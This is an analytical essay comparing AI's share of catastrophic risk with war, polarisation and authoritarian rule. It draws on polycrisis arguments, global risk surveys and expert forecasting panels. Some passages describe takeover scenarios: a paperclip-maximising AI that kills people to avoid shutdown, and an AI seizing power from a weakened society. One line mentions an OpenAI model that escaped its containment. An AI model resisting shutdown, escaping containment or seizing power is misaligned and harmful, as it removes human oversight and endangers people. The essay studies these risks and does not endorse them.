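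The evidence on polarisation is mixed. On January 23, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, which fits the claim that a divided country reverses its own laws. But he later changed direction, apparently because a visible danger mattered more than party loyalty. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed, above all Anthropic's Mythos. In June 2026 he signed an order that revived government review of powerful models before their release.

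That order was weaker than it might have been, though probably more because of industry pressure than polarisation. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump delayed signing it after companies and investors objected, and the final version allowed 30 days. Deadlock can also protect existing rules. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override the states' AI laws, and AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as not yet enacted in July. If Congress is too divided to pass the framework, the state laws will survive.

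Direct evidence is scarcest on how authoritarian government affects the danger from AI. The *New York Times* could publish its report about OpenAI because the American press is free, and a state-controlled newspaper could not easily have done the same to a company its government favoured. But democracies don't guarantee scrutiny, as Anthropic's power to veto METR's review showed. An authoritarian government could also halt a dangerous project without winning a vote, if officials told it the truth about the danger. The fifth premise is plausible here, but the argument for it is only about incentives.

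Rivalry is the best supported of the political conditions, because governments and companies have openly given it as a reason for moving fast. There is much less evidence about how much this haste raises the chance of a catastrophe.

### When AI supplies the crises

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) reverses the direction of cause and effect, with AI itself producing the interacting harms. Bales asks whether AI could still cause an existential catastrophe if the usual takeover story is wrong. He therefore assumes that no country or company will dominate the world in the coming decades, that people will be able to keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody will build an AI agent with unlimited ambitions.

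The argument is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact and so be much worse together than they would be separately, and that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The possible harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. As an example of the damage cyberattacks can do, Bales cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

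The harms interact mainly by reducing a society's ability to deal with problems:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening.

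From there, Bales describes three routes to an existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain so much power that nobody could take it back. Gradual disempowerment could leave AI systems running society and pursuing easily measured targets, such as economic output, in ways that harm human wellbeing. Or an AI system could seize power from a society too weak and confused to stop it, which could take less ability than seizing power from a healthy society.

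Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out most of the ways things could go well. This omission matters because the interactions could also reduce the harm. A dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation, as Bales acknowledges, and AI could help governments detect cyberattacks and disinformation. The argument also depends on AI weakening the state at one stage and giving rulers unprecedented control at another. Both could happen, in different countries or one after the other, but each added step makes the whole sequence less likely. If each of the three claims had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only 12.5%.

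Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk, two ways in which AI could destroy civilisation. The usual example of a decisive catastrophe is an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off, and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including human bodies. There is one cause, and nothing can counteract it, because each resource the AI gains makes it better at gaining more. The obvious doubt is whether anyone would build a system both so powerful and so single-minded.

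The accumulative example, which Kasirzadeh calls the "perfect storm", is set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. People no longer know which information to trust, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and automated systems in hospitals fail. Governments can't cooperate because each has its own emergency, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

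One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread widely, but it gives little reason to think the collapse would last, since most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years.

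Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as realistic and proposes monitoring for early warnings and simulating how the harms interact. That would help, but nobody has yet specified the thresholds beyond which a society could not recover, so almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm the theory.

Kasirzadeh suggests controlling decisive risks centrally, much as countries try to control nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, many regulators would each monitor one part of society and share what they found. On this view, protecting a power grid or a court from collapse is also AI safety work.

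### Whether AI becomes less important

The financier George Soros (2023) gives AI the largest role. In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, he calls it the main source of the polycrisis, ahead of climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This is hard to accept as a causal claim, because the pandemic and the invasion both began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, where Soros begins his account of AI. He also discusses the three sources in turn without explaining how AI made the other two worse. Soros warned that AI would play a dangerous part in the 2024 elections, but in early 2025 Bales judged that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

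Soros's argument about regulation is stronger. He thinks rules on AI would have to apply worldwide, because anyone who evaded them would gain an advantage. But open and closed societies disagree about what to regulate and why, so worldwide rules are unattainable. In this case, AI is dangerous largely because of a political conflict that already existed. This supports the view that context shapes AI risk more than it supports the view that AI is the main source of the other crises.

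Whether this makes AI less important depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI safe. If a few more years of careful work would be enough, as under Gan's common rule, rivalry is responsible for nearly all of the danger, and diplomacy might prevent more of it than engineering. If nobody can solve alignment even with decades of work, a slower race only postpones the catastrophe, and cooperation would have to stop the most dangerous development. In either case the catastrophe would still come from AI, and even a peaceful world might lose control of advanced AI.

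If the shortest forecasts are right, such systems will arrive before America and China can end their rivalry. The realistic aim would then be a narrow agreement that works even if the two governments distrust each other, perhaps starting with the largest data centres.

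## What surveys of leaders and specialists rank first

Whether governments seek even a narrow agreement on AI depends partly on how their leaders and advisers rank AI against other dangers. Three large surveys published in 2026 each had a different top risk: geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and investment controls as weapons), inaction on climate change, and AI.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly meeting of leaders in Davos, published its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) in January. The United Nations released its second Global Risk Report in September. The polling company Ipsos published its *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) in October, based on a survey it runs every year for the insurer AXA.

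According to Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2025* (2025), AXA sent the previous year's expert questionnaire to specialists inside the company and to outsiders who were mainly its clients and brokers, so its "experts" are not a cross-section of people who study global risk. Ipsos questioned the general public separately. Both groups were asked to rank ten risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years, according to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025).

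| | World Economic Forum | United Nations | Ipsos, for AXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Over 1,300 people in business, government, academia, civil society and international bodies | 1,300 people in similar fields, from 155 countries | In 2025, 3,595 experts in 57 countries and about 23,000 members of the public in 18 |
| Risks on the list | 33 | 28 | 25 in 2025 |
| What people judged | Severity over two years and over ten | Likelihood and severity (combined as "importance"), timing and preparedness | Impact on society over five to ten years |
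| Ranked first | Geoeconomic confrontation over two years, extreme weather over ten | Inaction on climate change, for importance | AI and big data among experts, climate change among the public |

### Where the four risks stand

For each risk, the next table uses the closest item in each survey. Some risks have importance ranks only in the first UN report, United Nations (2024), and the table marks those ranks with that year.

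| | World Economic Forum, two years | World Economic Forum, ten years | United Nations | Ipsos, AXA's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30th | 5th | 24th for preparedness; 17th for importance in 2024 | 1st |
| Armed conflict | 5th, for conflict involving states | Outside the top ten | Top six for importance, for large-scale war | 3rd, for "geopolitical instability" |
| Polarisation | 3rd | 9th | No exact match; "social cohesion collapse" was 20th in 2024 | No exact match; social tensions 6th, social fragmentation 7th |
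| Authoritarian rule | No item; erosion of rights and freedoms 8th | No item; erosion of rights and freedoms outside the top ten | No item; "rule of law collapse" was 13th in 2024 | No match in the top ten |

Authoritarian rule could not have come first in the Forum's survey or the UN's, however much respondents feared it, because neither list includes it. Someone who worries about dictatorship has to choose a partial substitute, such as the erosion of rights. (The UN might find it awkward to list authoritarian rule as a danger, since many of its members practise it.)

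The surveys are also a poor measure of concern about existential risk. The World Economic Forum counts a risk as global if it would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", but it doesn't specify the proportion or require the harm to be permanent. AI's rank therefore can't show how many respondents fear a takeover rather than, say, mass unemployment.

News coverage oversimplified the UN's findings on war. The headline of allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, contradicts the importance ranking, in which inaction on climate change came first. The story itself reports a narrower finding, that war was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, links to other risks and institutions' lack of preparedness. Xinhua's *Fear for major war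 grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) specifies that war's 16-place rise, the largest of any risk, was in imminence. War was already 10th in importance in 2024, so it could not have risen 16 places on that measure.

In the UN survey's best-known result, 36% of respondents expect large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. If every respondent saw a 40% chance of war within a year but thought a later date more likely, the share expecting it within a year could be zero. Respondents may also have had different wars in mind. In 2024 the UN asked when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity. If it asked the same question in 2026, someone who thought the war in Ukraine already had such an impact might have given the same answer as someone who expected a war between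 great powers.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between AI's 30th place in the Forum's survey and its first place in AXA's comes from the time horizon. The Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list. Geoeconomic confrontation fell from first to 19th and was the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe. AXA's horizon of five to ten years is much closer to the Forum's longer one, so a fair comparison is between AI's fifth place in the Forum's survey and its first place in AXA's.

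Some of the remaining difference is explained by when the surveys were done. The World Economic Forum collected its answers in August and September 2025, and its respondents ranked AI fifth over the longer term. AXA's experts, a very different group, answered in May and June 2025 and ranked AI fourth over roughly the same horizon. The big disagreement appears only when the Forum's two-year ranking is compared with a survey published nine months after it.

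The choice of respondents probably affects the rankings too, although its effect is hard to separate from the rest. In AXA (2025), 89% of the experts agreed that insurers have an important role in protecting against future risks, compared with 72% of the public. This is unsurprising, since the experts were an insurer's staff, brokers and clients, and their view of AI may also reflect the claims and losses they deal with. Rankings also differ by region. In 2024 AI was among the UN's ten most important risks in only two of the seven regions, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and North Africa and Western Asia. By 2026, according to allAfrica, AI-related risks had entered the top ten in Europe and North America. A survey with more respondents from one of these regions could have given AI a different rank.

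Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey broadly agreed on the most severe risks across ages and professions. Academics, unlike respondents as a whole, included armed conflict in their top ten for the next decade, and people under 30 included biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Since the differences between groups were fairly small, the instructions respondents receive may matter more than their occupations.

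The Forum's respondents ranked AI eighth among risks for 2026 but 30th over two years. The different question formats explain this better than an expectation that the danger from AI would recede in 2027 and then return. For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4%, or about 50 people, picked AI. For the longer periods, respondents rated the severity of every risk. A small, very worried group can move a risk far up the list when each person picks only one, but it has much less effect on an overall rating.

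The UN's importance score combines likelihood with severity, so a terrible but unlikely event can rank below a moderate one that is already happening. In 2024, weapons of mass destruction came 16th, one place above AI. The scores were also very close. War scored 32.6 in 10th place, AI 31.0 in 17th and the collapse of social cohesion 30.4 in 20th, so a fairly small change of opinion could have moved any of them several places.

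In 2026, AI ranked 24th out of 28 risks for how well prepared respondents thought multilateral institutions were. A low rank need not mean a large gap, since in 2024 AI's preparedness score was 4.1, compared with an average of 4.3. AXA's experts were more emphatic. Of those who put AI among their top risks, only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did. These answers support giving AI more attention than it gets now, but because they are about preparedness rather than danger, they are also compatible with AI being a smaller danger than war.

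Two of the surveys also asked how risks affect one another, and neither group of respondents seems to regard AI as the main cause of the other risks. The World Economic Forum reports that its respondents saw inequality as the most interconnected risk over the next decade. In the UN survey, the strongest of 705 links between risks was from geopolitical tension to war.

### How the list changes the ranking

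AI also ranks low in some rankings because the risks it contributes to are listed separately. The World Economic Forum suggests that its respondents may have seen AI over the next two years as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. In its two-year ranking, misinformation came second and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI can make both worse. The UN lists misinformation, cybersecurity breakdown and technology-driven concentration of power separately from AI. AXA, by contrast, combines AI and big data in one item, though it keeps cyber risks separate.

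The way a survey divides risks into items can affect which risk ranks first. Suppose 100 people each name the risk that worries them most, and one version of the survey lists AI as a single item while another splits it into three.

| | Votes with one AI item | Votes with three AI items |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | Not listed |
| Loss of control of AI | Not listed | 16 |
| Misinformation made with AI | Not listed | 14 |
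| Cyberattacks using AI | Not listed | 10 |
| Climate change | 32 | 32 |
| War | 28 | 28 |

AI ranks first in one version, while its highest item ranks third in the other. People's views are the same in both, with 40 people more worried about AI than about anything else.

Even when respondents rate every risk, AI's rank can depend on whether the survey lists it as one item or several. Suppose half of the respondents rate loss of control over AI at 9 out of 10 and AI-generated misinformation at 3, and the other half do the opposite. If the survey lists AI as a single item and respondents rate it by what they fear most about it, it averages 9. If the survey lists the two risks separately, each averages 6. A war that everyone rates 7 would rank below AI in the first survey and above both AI items in the second.

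The Forum's 2026 survey answers allow a rough version of this calculation, because each person chose only one risk and the shares can be added. AI received 4%, misinformation 7% and cyber insecurity 3%. Their total of 14% would tie with armed conflict for second place on the original list. This total is an upper limit on AI's share through these items, since people also spread misinformation and break into computers without AI.

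But conflict is also split across several items. Armed conflict and geoeconomic confrontation together received 32%, and there are separate items for violence within states and for weapons of mass destruction. Merging the AI items but not the conflict items favours AI. Polarisation is also split in AXA's survey, where social tensions and social fragmentation ranked sixth and seventh. A single item covering both might well have ranked higher.

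Splitting a subject into several survey items can also make it look more dominant, because it can then take several places in the ranking. Half of the Forum's top ten risks for the next decade are environmental, including the first three: extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems. If those three were combined into one item that still ranked above AI, AI would rise from fifth to third.

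No neutral list of risks exists that would settle the matter. The United Nations took more care than most with its list, reviewing over 40 risk reports, finding more than 100 risks and reducing them to 28 after consulting outside stakeholders. The list is therefore less likely to omit a common worry, but it doesn't resolve whether an AI system that helps to start a war should count under AI, war or both.

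### Whether the rankings predict events

The Forum describes a range of possible futures, and the UN calls its report a snapshot of perceptions. Neither presents its ranking as a forecast, but readers often treat the rankings as warnings, so comparing past editions with what happened is useful.

The Forum's short-range rankings seem to mostly follow events. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) recounts that the 2023 edition ranked a cost-of-living crisis first over the next two years. Prices had surged in 2022, and global inflation then fell over the period the ranking covered, although many things stayed expensive. Geoeconomic confrontation ranked ninth over two years in the 2025 edition, then rose to first after a year of trade disputes.

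The ten-year rankings did slightly better in that case. Respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation ninth in both 2022 and 2023, so some of them anticipated it, but this is weak evidence of successful prediction because a list of ten risks will usually include one that later gets worse. Not every ranking changes with the news. Polarisation has been in the two-year top five in every edition since 2022, and it is the only risk to have stayed in both the two-year and ten-year top tens in all of those editions.

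AXA's experts also seem to respond to recent events. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), they had ranked climate change first every year since 2018 except 2020, when Covid-19 spread around the world. In 2026 AI rose from fourth to first among them and from seventh to second among the public. Insurance specialists and ordinary people have different knowledge, so the sharp rise in both groups within a year suggests that they were reacting to the same news. That news included models that could find security flaws at great speed and the OpenAI model that escaped its containment.

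Reacting to news is often sensible. The recent rise in conflicts between states, for example, was a good reason to worry more about a large war. But a risk ranked this way rises after the danger has become visible, which is late for a risk we might get only one chance to address. Ranks are also relative. Atlas Magazine's *AXA releases 12th edition Future Risks Report* (2025) lists geopolitical instability second in 2025. It fell to third in 2026, but this doesn't show that AXA's experts thought the world had become more peaceful.

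A risk can also fall in the rankings without becoming less dangerous. The United Nations found that biological risks and new pandemics fell further in perceived importance between 2024 and 2026 than any other risk it asked about, which it links to the six years since Covid-19. Over the same two years, AI models became more capable, and Ord's worry that they could help more people make a pathogen became harder to dismiss. The UN warns that risks which attract less attention often lose funding.

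## What forecasters say about AI's share of catastrophic risk

Rankings show how people order the risks but not how large they think each one is, so some researchers have asked for probabilities. The most direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2026 asked each participant to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and the chance of one from any cause. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the share of the total risk that each person attributes to AI.

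### A panel of experts in 2026

The institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy.

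The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. For the questions about catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to assume a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. The scenarios, as Murphy and colleagues first worded them, include some concrete examples:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.
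- With rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. No freelance programmer can outperform it, and it completes years of research in months or even days.

Both scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, not how widely people use it. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

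| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress therefore makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely over the century. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on this scale could happen.

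Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of each person's estimate, and the median among experts was about 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Ord's estimates of existential risk imply a share of 60%, close to the experts' median with rapid progress. On these figures, AI accounts for most of the risk only if it improves quickly.

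We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how experts think AI affects the other risks. With rapid progress, other causes contribute about 5 percentage points (15 minus 10). With slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7% and other causes contribute 4.7 points. Medians don't combine exactly, but the experts apparently expect rapid AI progress to add its own risk without changing the others much. That doesn't fit McAleese's idea that safe, superintelligent AI could eliminate the other risks, unless the experts doubt that such AI will be safe.

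It is harder to find out which scenario the experts expect. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts were instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panellists to call it rapid, would have answered 23% for rapid progress despite seeing no chance of it.

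The 67% share applies to the rapid scenario, which later answers suggest most of the experts think is unlikely by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work will exist before 2100. If it does, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050.

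But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours at the same success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This doesn't make the rapid scenario likely, because progress could be faster than in the slow scenario and only match the moderate one.

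### What it means for AI to cause a catastrophe

The institute asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers many of the most likely cases. A terrorist might design a virus with a chatbot's help, a general might order a nuclear strike after software mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, or two countries might go to war over which of them will build superintelligence first. One panellist could count all three as AI catastrophes and another could count none.

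Suppose the 15% total breaks down like this (the figures are invented):

| Type of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| AI systems act against people on their own | 4 points |
| People cause the catastrophe, but could not have done so without AI | 6 points |
| AI plays no important part | 5 points |

Two people who agree completely about what might happen will give AI different shares if one counts only the first row (27%) and the other counts the first two (67%).

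The panellists' written explanations suggest that this was a source of disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a low share treated the main non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right. The first argument is too broad. It is just as hard to imagine a catastrophe in 2080 that doesn't involve electricity, but nobody would attribute the catastrophe to electricity. AI deserves a share only where the catastrophe would have been less likely, or less severe, without it.

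The 67% also doesn't leave only 33% for war, dictatorship and everything else, because attributable shares can overlap.

Wave 9 covered authoritarian rule separately. EIU classifies eight of the ten largest economies as democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. These probabilities are high, because each country would have to drop from democracy past EIU's hybrid category to authoritarian in fourteen years. Some panellists argued that rapid progress would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

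When the institute made no assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. That answer can't show how much of the 25% is due to AI, because an expert can expect no change and still see a 25% chance of something much worse. The 25% is also not an estimate of lock-in, because a country that becomes authoritarian may recover.

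### The 2022 tournament

The institute had compared AI with other dangers once before, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects related to existential risk. They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

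A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100:

| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Whether AI ranked first depended on which of these outcomes they were forecasting. In their forecasts, AI accounted for about 24% of the total risk of catastrophe and 38% of the total risk of extinction.

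The AI experts gave much higher figures than the superforecasters, 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert across all subjects put the chance of any catastrophe at 20%. Dividing 12% by 20% gives AI a 60% share, although the two figures come from different groups. Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, so general pessimism among experts doesn't fully explain the gap on AI.

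Four months of discussion hardly reduced the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

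The format may partly explain the divide. Former participants described written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, whose replies could take more than a week. One participant had forgotten the details of the question by then. But a smaller, more focused exercise had a similar divide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

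Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower figure is right, because the group had only five people, and someone can be good at guessing what others believe but still be wrong about AI.

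### Who had been right by 2025

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
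| Average chance given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% | |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. In every row, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology (the last two rows). Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

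The results are a good reason to think superforecasters underestimated AI risk in 2022, because their estimates depended partly on how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from the 0.225% they had given for extinction by AI. The AI experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%.

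Even with the same assumption about timing, the experts' figure was six times as high, down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement was apparently about what advanced AI would do, which faster progress in mathematics can't settle.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was related to their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. These results therefore give little basis for choosing whose long-run estimates to trust, and the experts' better record on AI doesn't prove that their 12% estimate is right. The test was fairly weak, though, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with judging an unprecedented technology.

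Superforecasters have since raised their ratings of AI's importance more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 panellists in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale up to 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. In Wave 9, superforecasters were more worried than experts on at least one question, giving a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

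### The study of 272 AI specialists

A survey with a different design produced much higher numbers. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times. After the first and second rounds, held in September and October 2025, participants saw the group's ratings and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers.

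For each AI risk within their expertise, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions against AI risks, and then assuming that practical, cost-effective precautions would be taken. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

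| | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Axios overstated the top results when it summed them up as a 20% risk of harm "that could kill millions", because financial losses and intangible harms also count as catastrophic on the specialists' scale. The financial threshold is $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

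Comparing the specialists' estimates with the expert panel's suggests that the other harms matter a great deal. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The specialists gave a higher figure for one AI risk alone, even though their threshold was 20,000 times as high for deaths and the same for financial damage. Either they were counting intangible harm or they were much more worried than the panel.

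The 24 percentages can't be added up either. Eighteen risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. One cyberattack could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition.

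The study is least useful for comparing AI with authoritarian rule, because its scale counts authoritarian lock-in as a harm that AI can do. A specialist who feared a permanent dictatorship would therefore have given a higher estimate for an AI risk, most obviously the centralisation of power. The study similarly treats polarisation as an AI risk. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 21.6% of the specialists included the loss of a shared sense of reality, the same proportion as chose dangerous capabilities.

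Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about wars, dictatorships or divisions unrelated to AI, so their results can't show AI's share of overall catastrophic risk. The results can help a government decide which AI risks to tackle first, and they show that many AI specialists worry about political outcomes as well as about machines that escape control.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to spend hours estimating the chance of disaster may be more worried than those who decline. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through channels that included a public form where people could nominate themselves. The specialists also rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people often choose a field because they think it is important.

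The institute's surveys have a similar problem. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as a leading threat, so part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who took part. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

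For the newer panel, Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of participating experts had ties to effective altruism, double the proportion among those invited. Giving these experts less weight to restore the original balance hardly changed the results, but the check covered only the first three surveys, which were mainly about AI's progress and adoption. Ties to effective altruism could matter more for a question about mass death. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody measured. If worried economists are more likely to join than relaxed ones, giving economists as a group the right weight won't remove that bias.

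Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the format in which people are asked to answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The examples of other probabilities that people saw may have contributed to the difference. In a discussion of the results, an institute employee thought that experts would be less affected, since most already had considered views, and that superforecasters were more used to thinking about probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by even a factor of 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction would become about 1 in 33,000.

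*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists question wording, the selection of respondents and anchoring on suggested numbers among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It notes that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel's trends are therefore more reliable than its absolute estimates. If the same people answer the same question a year later and their estimates double, new wording or new members can't explain the change, but the original estimates could still have been ten times too high.

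AI's share of the total risk may also be more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. If someone exaggerates every danger threefold, AI's share stays the same. But the share will be too high if people exaggerate AI in particular, which is the more likely error on a panel of AI experts. Experts and superforecasters differed widely on AI but only slightly on nuclear war, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

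A high share of catastrophic risk isn't enough to decide whether society should slow AI down, because AI may also save lives. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. If that gap lasted for fifty years, rapid progress would prevent about 58 million deaths. The extra 8 percentage points of catastrophic risk by 2100 amount to at least 64 million expected deaths at today's population. The two totals are close, but the first leaves out all other medical benefits and the second assumes that a catastrophe would kill only 10% of people, the minimum to count as one.

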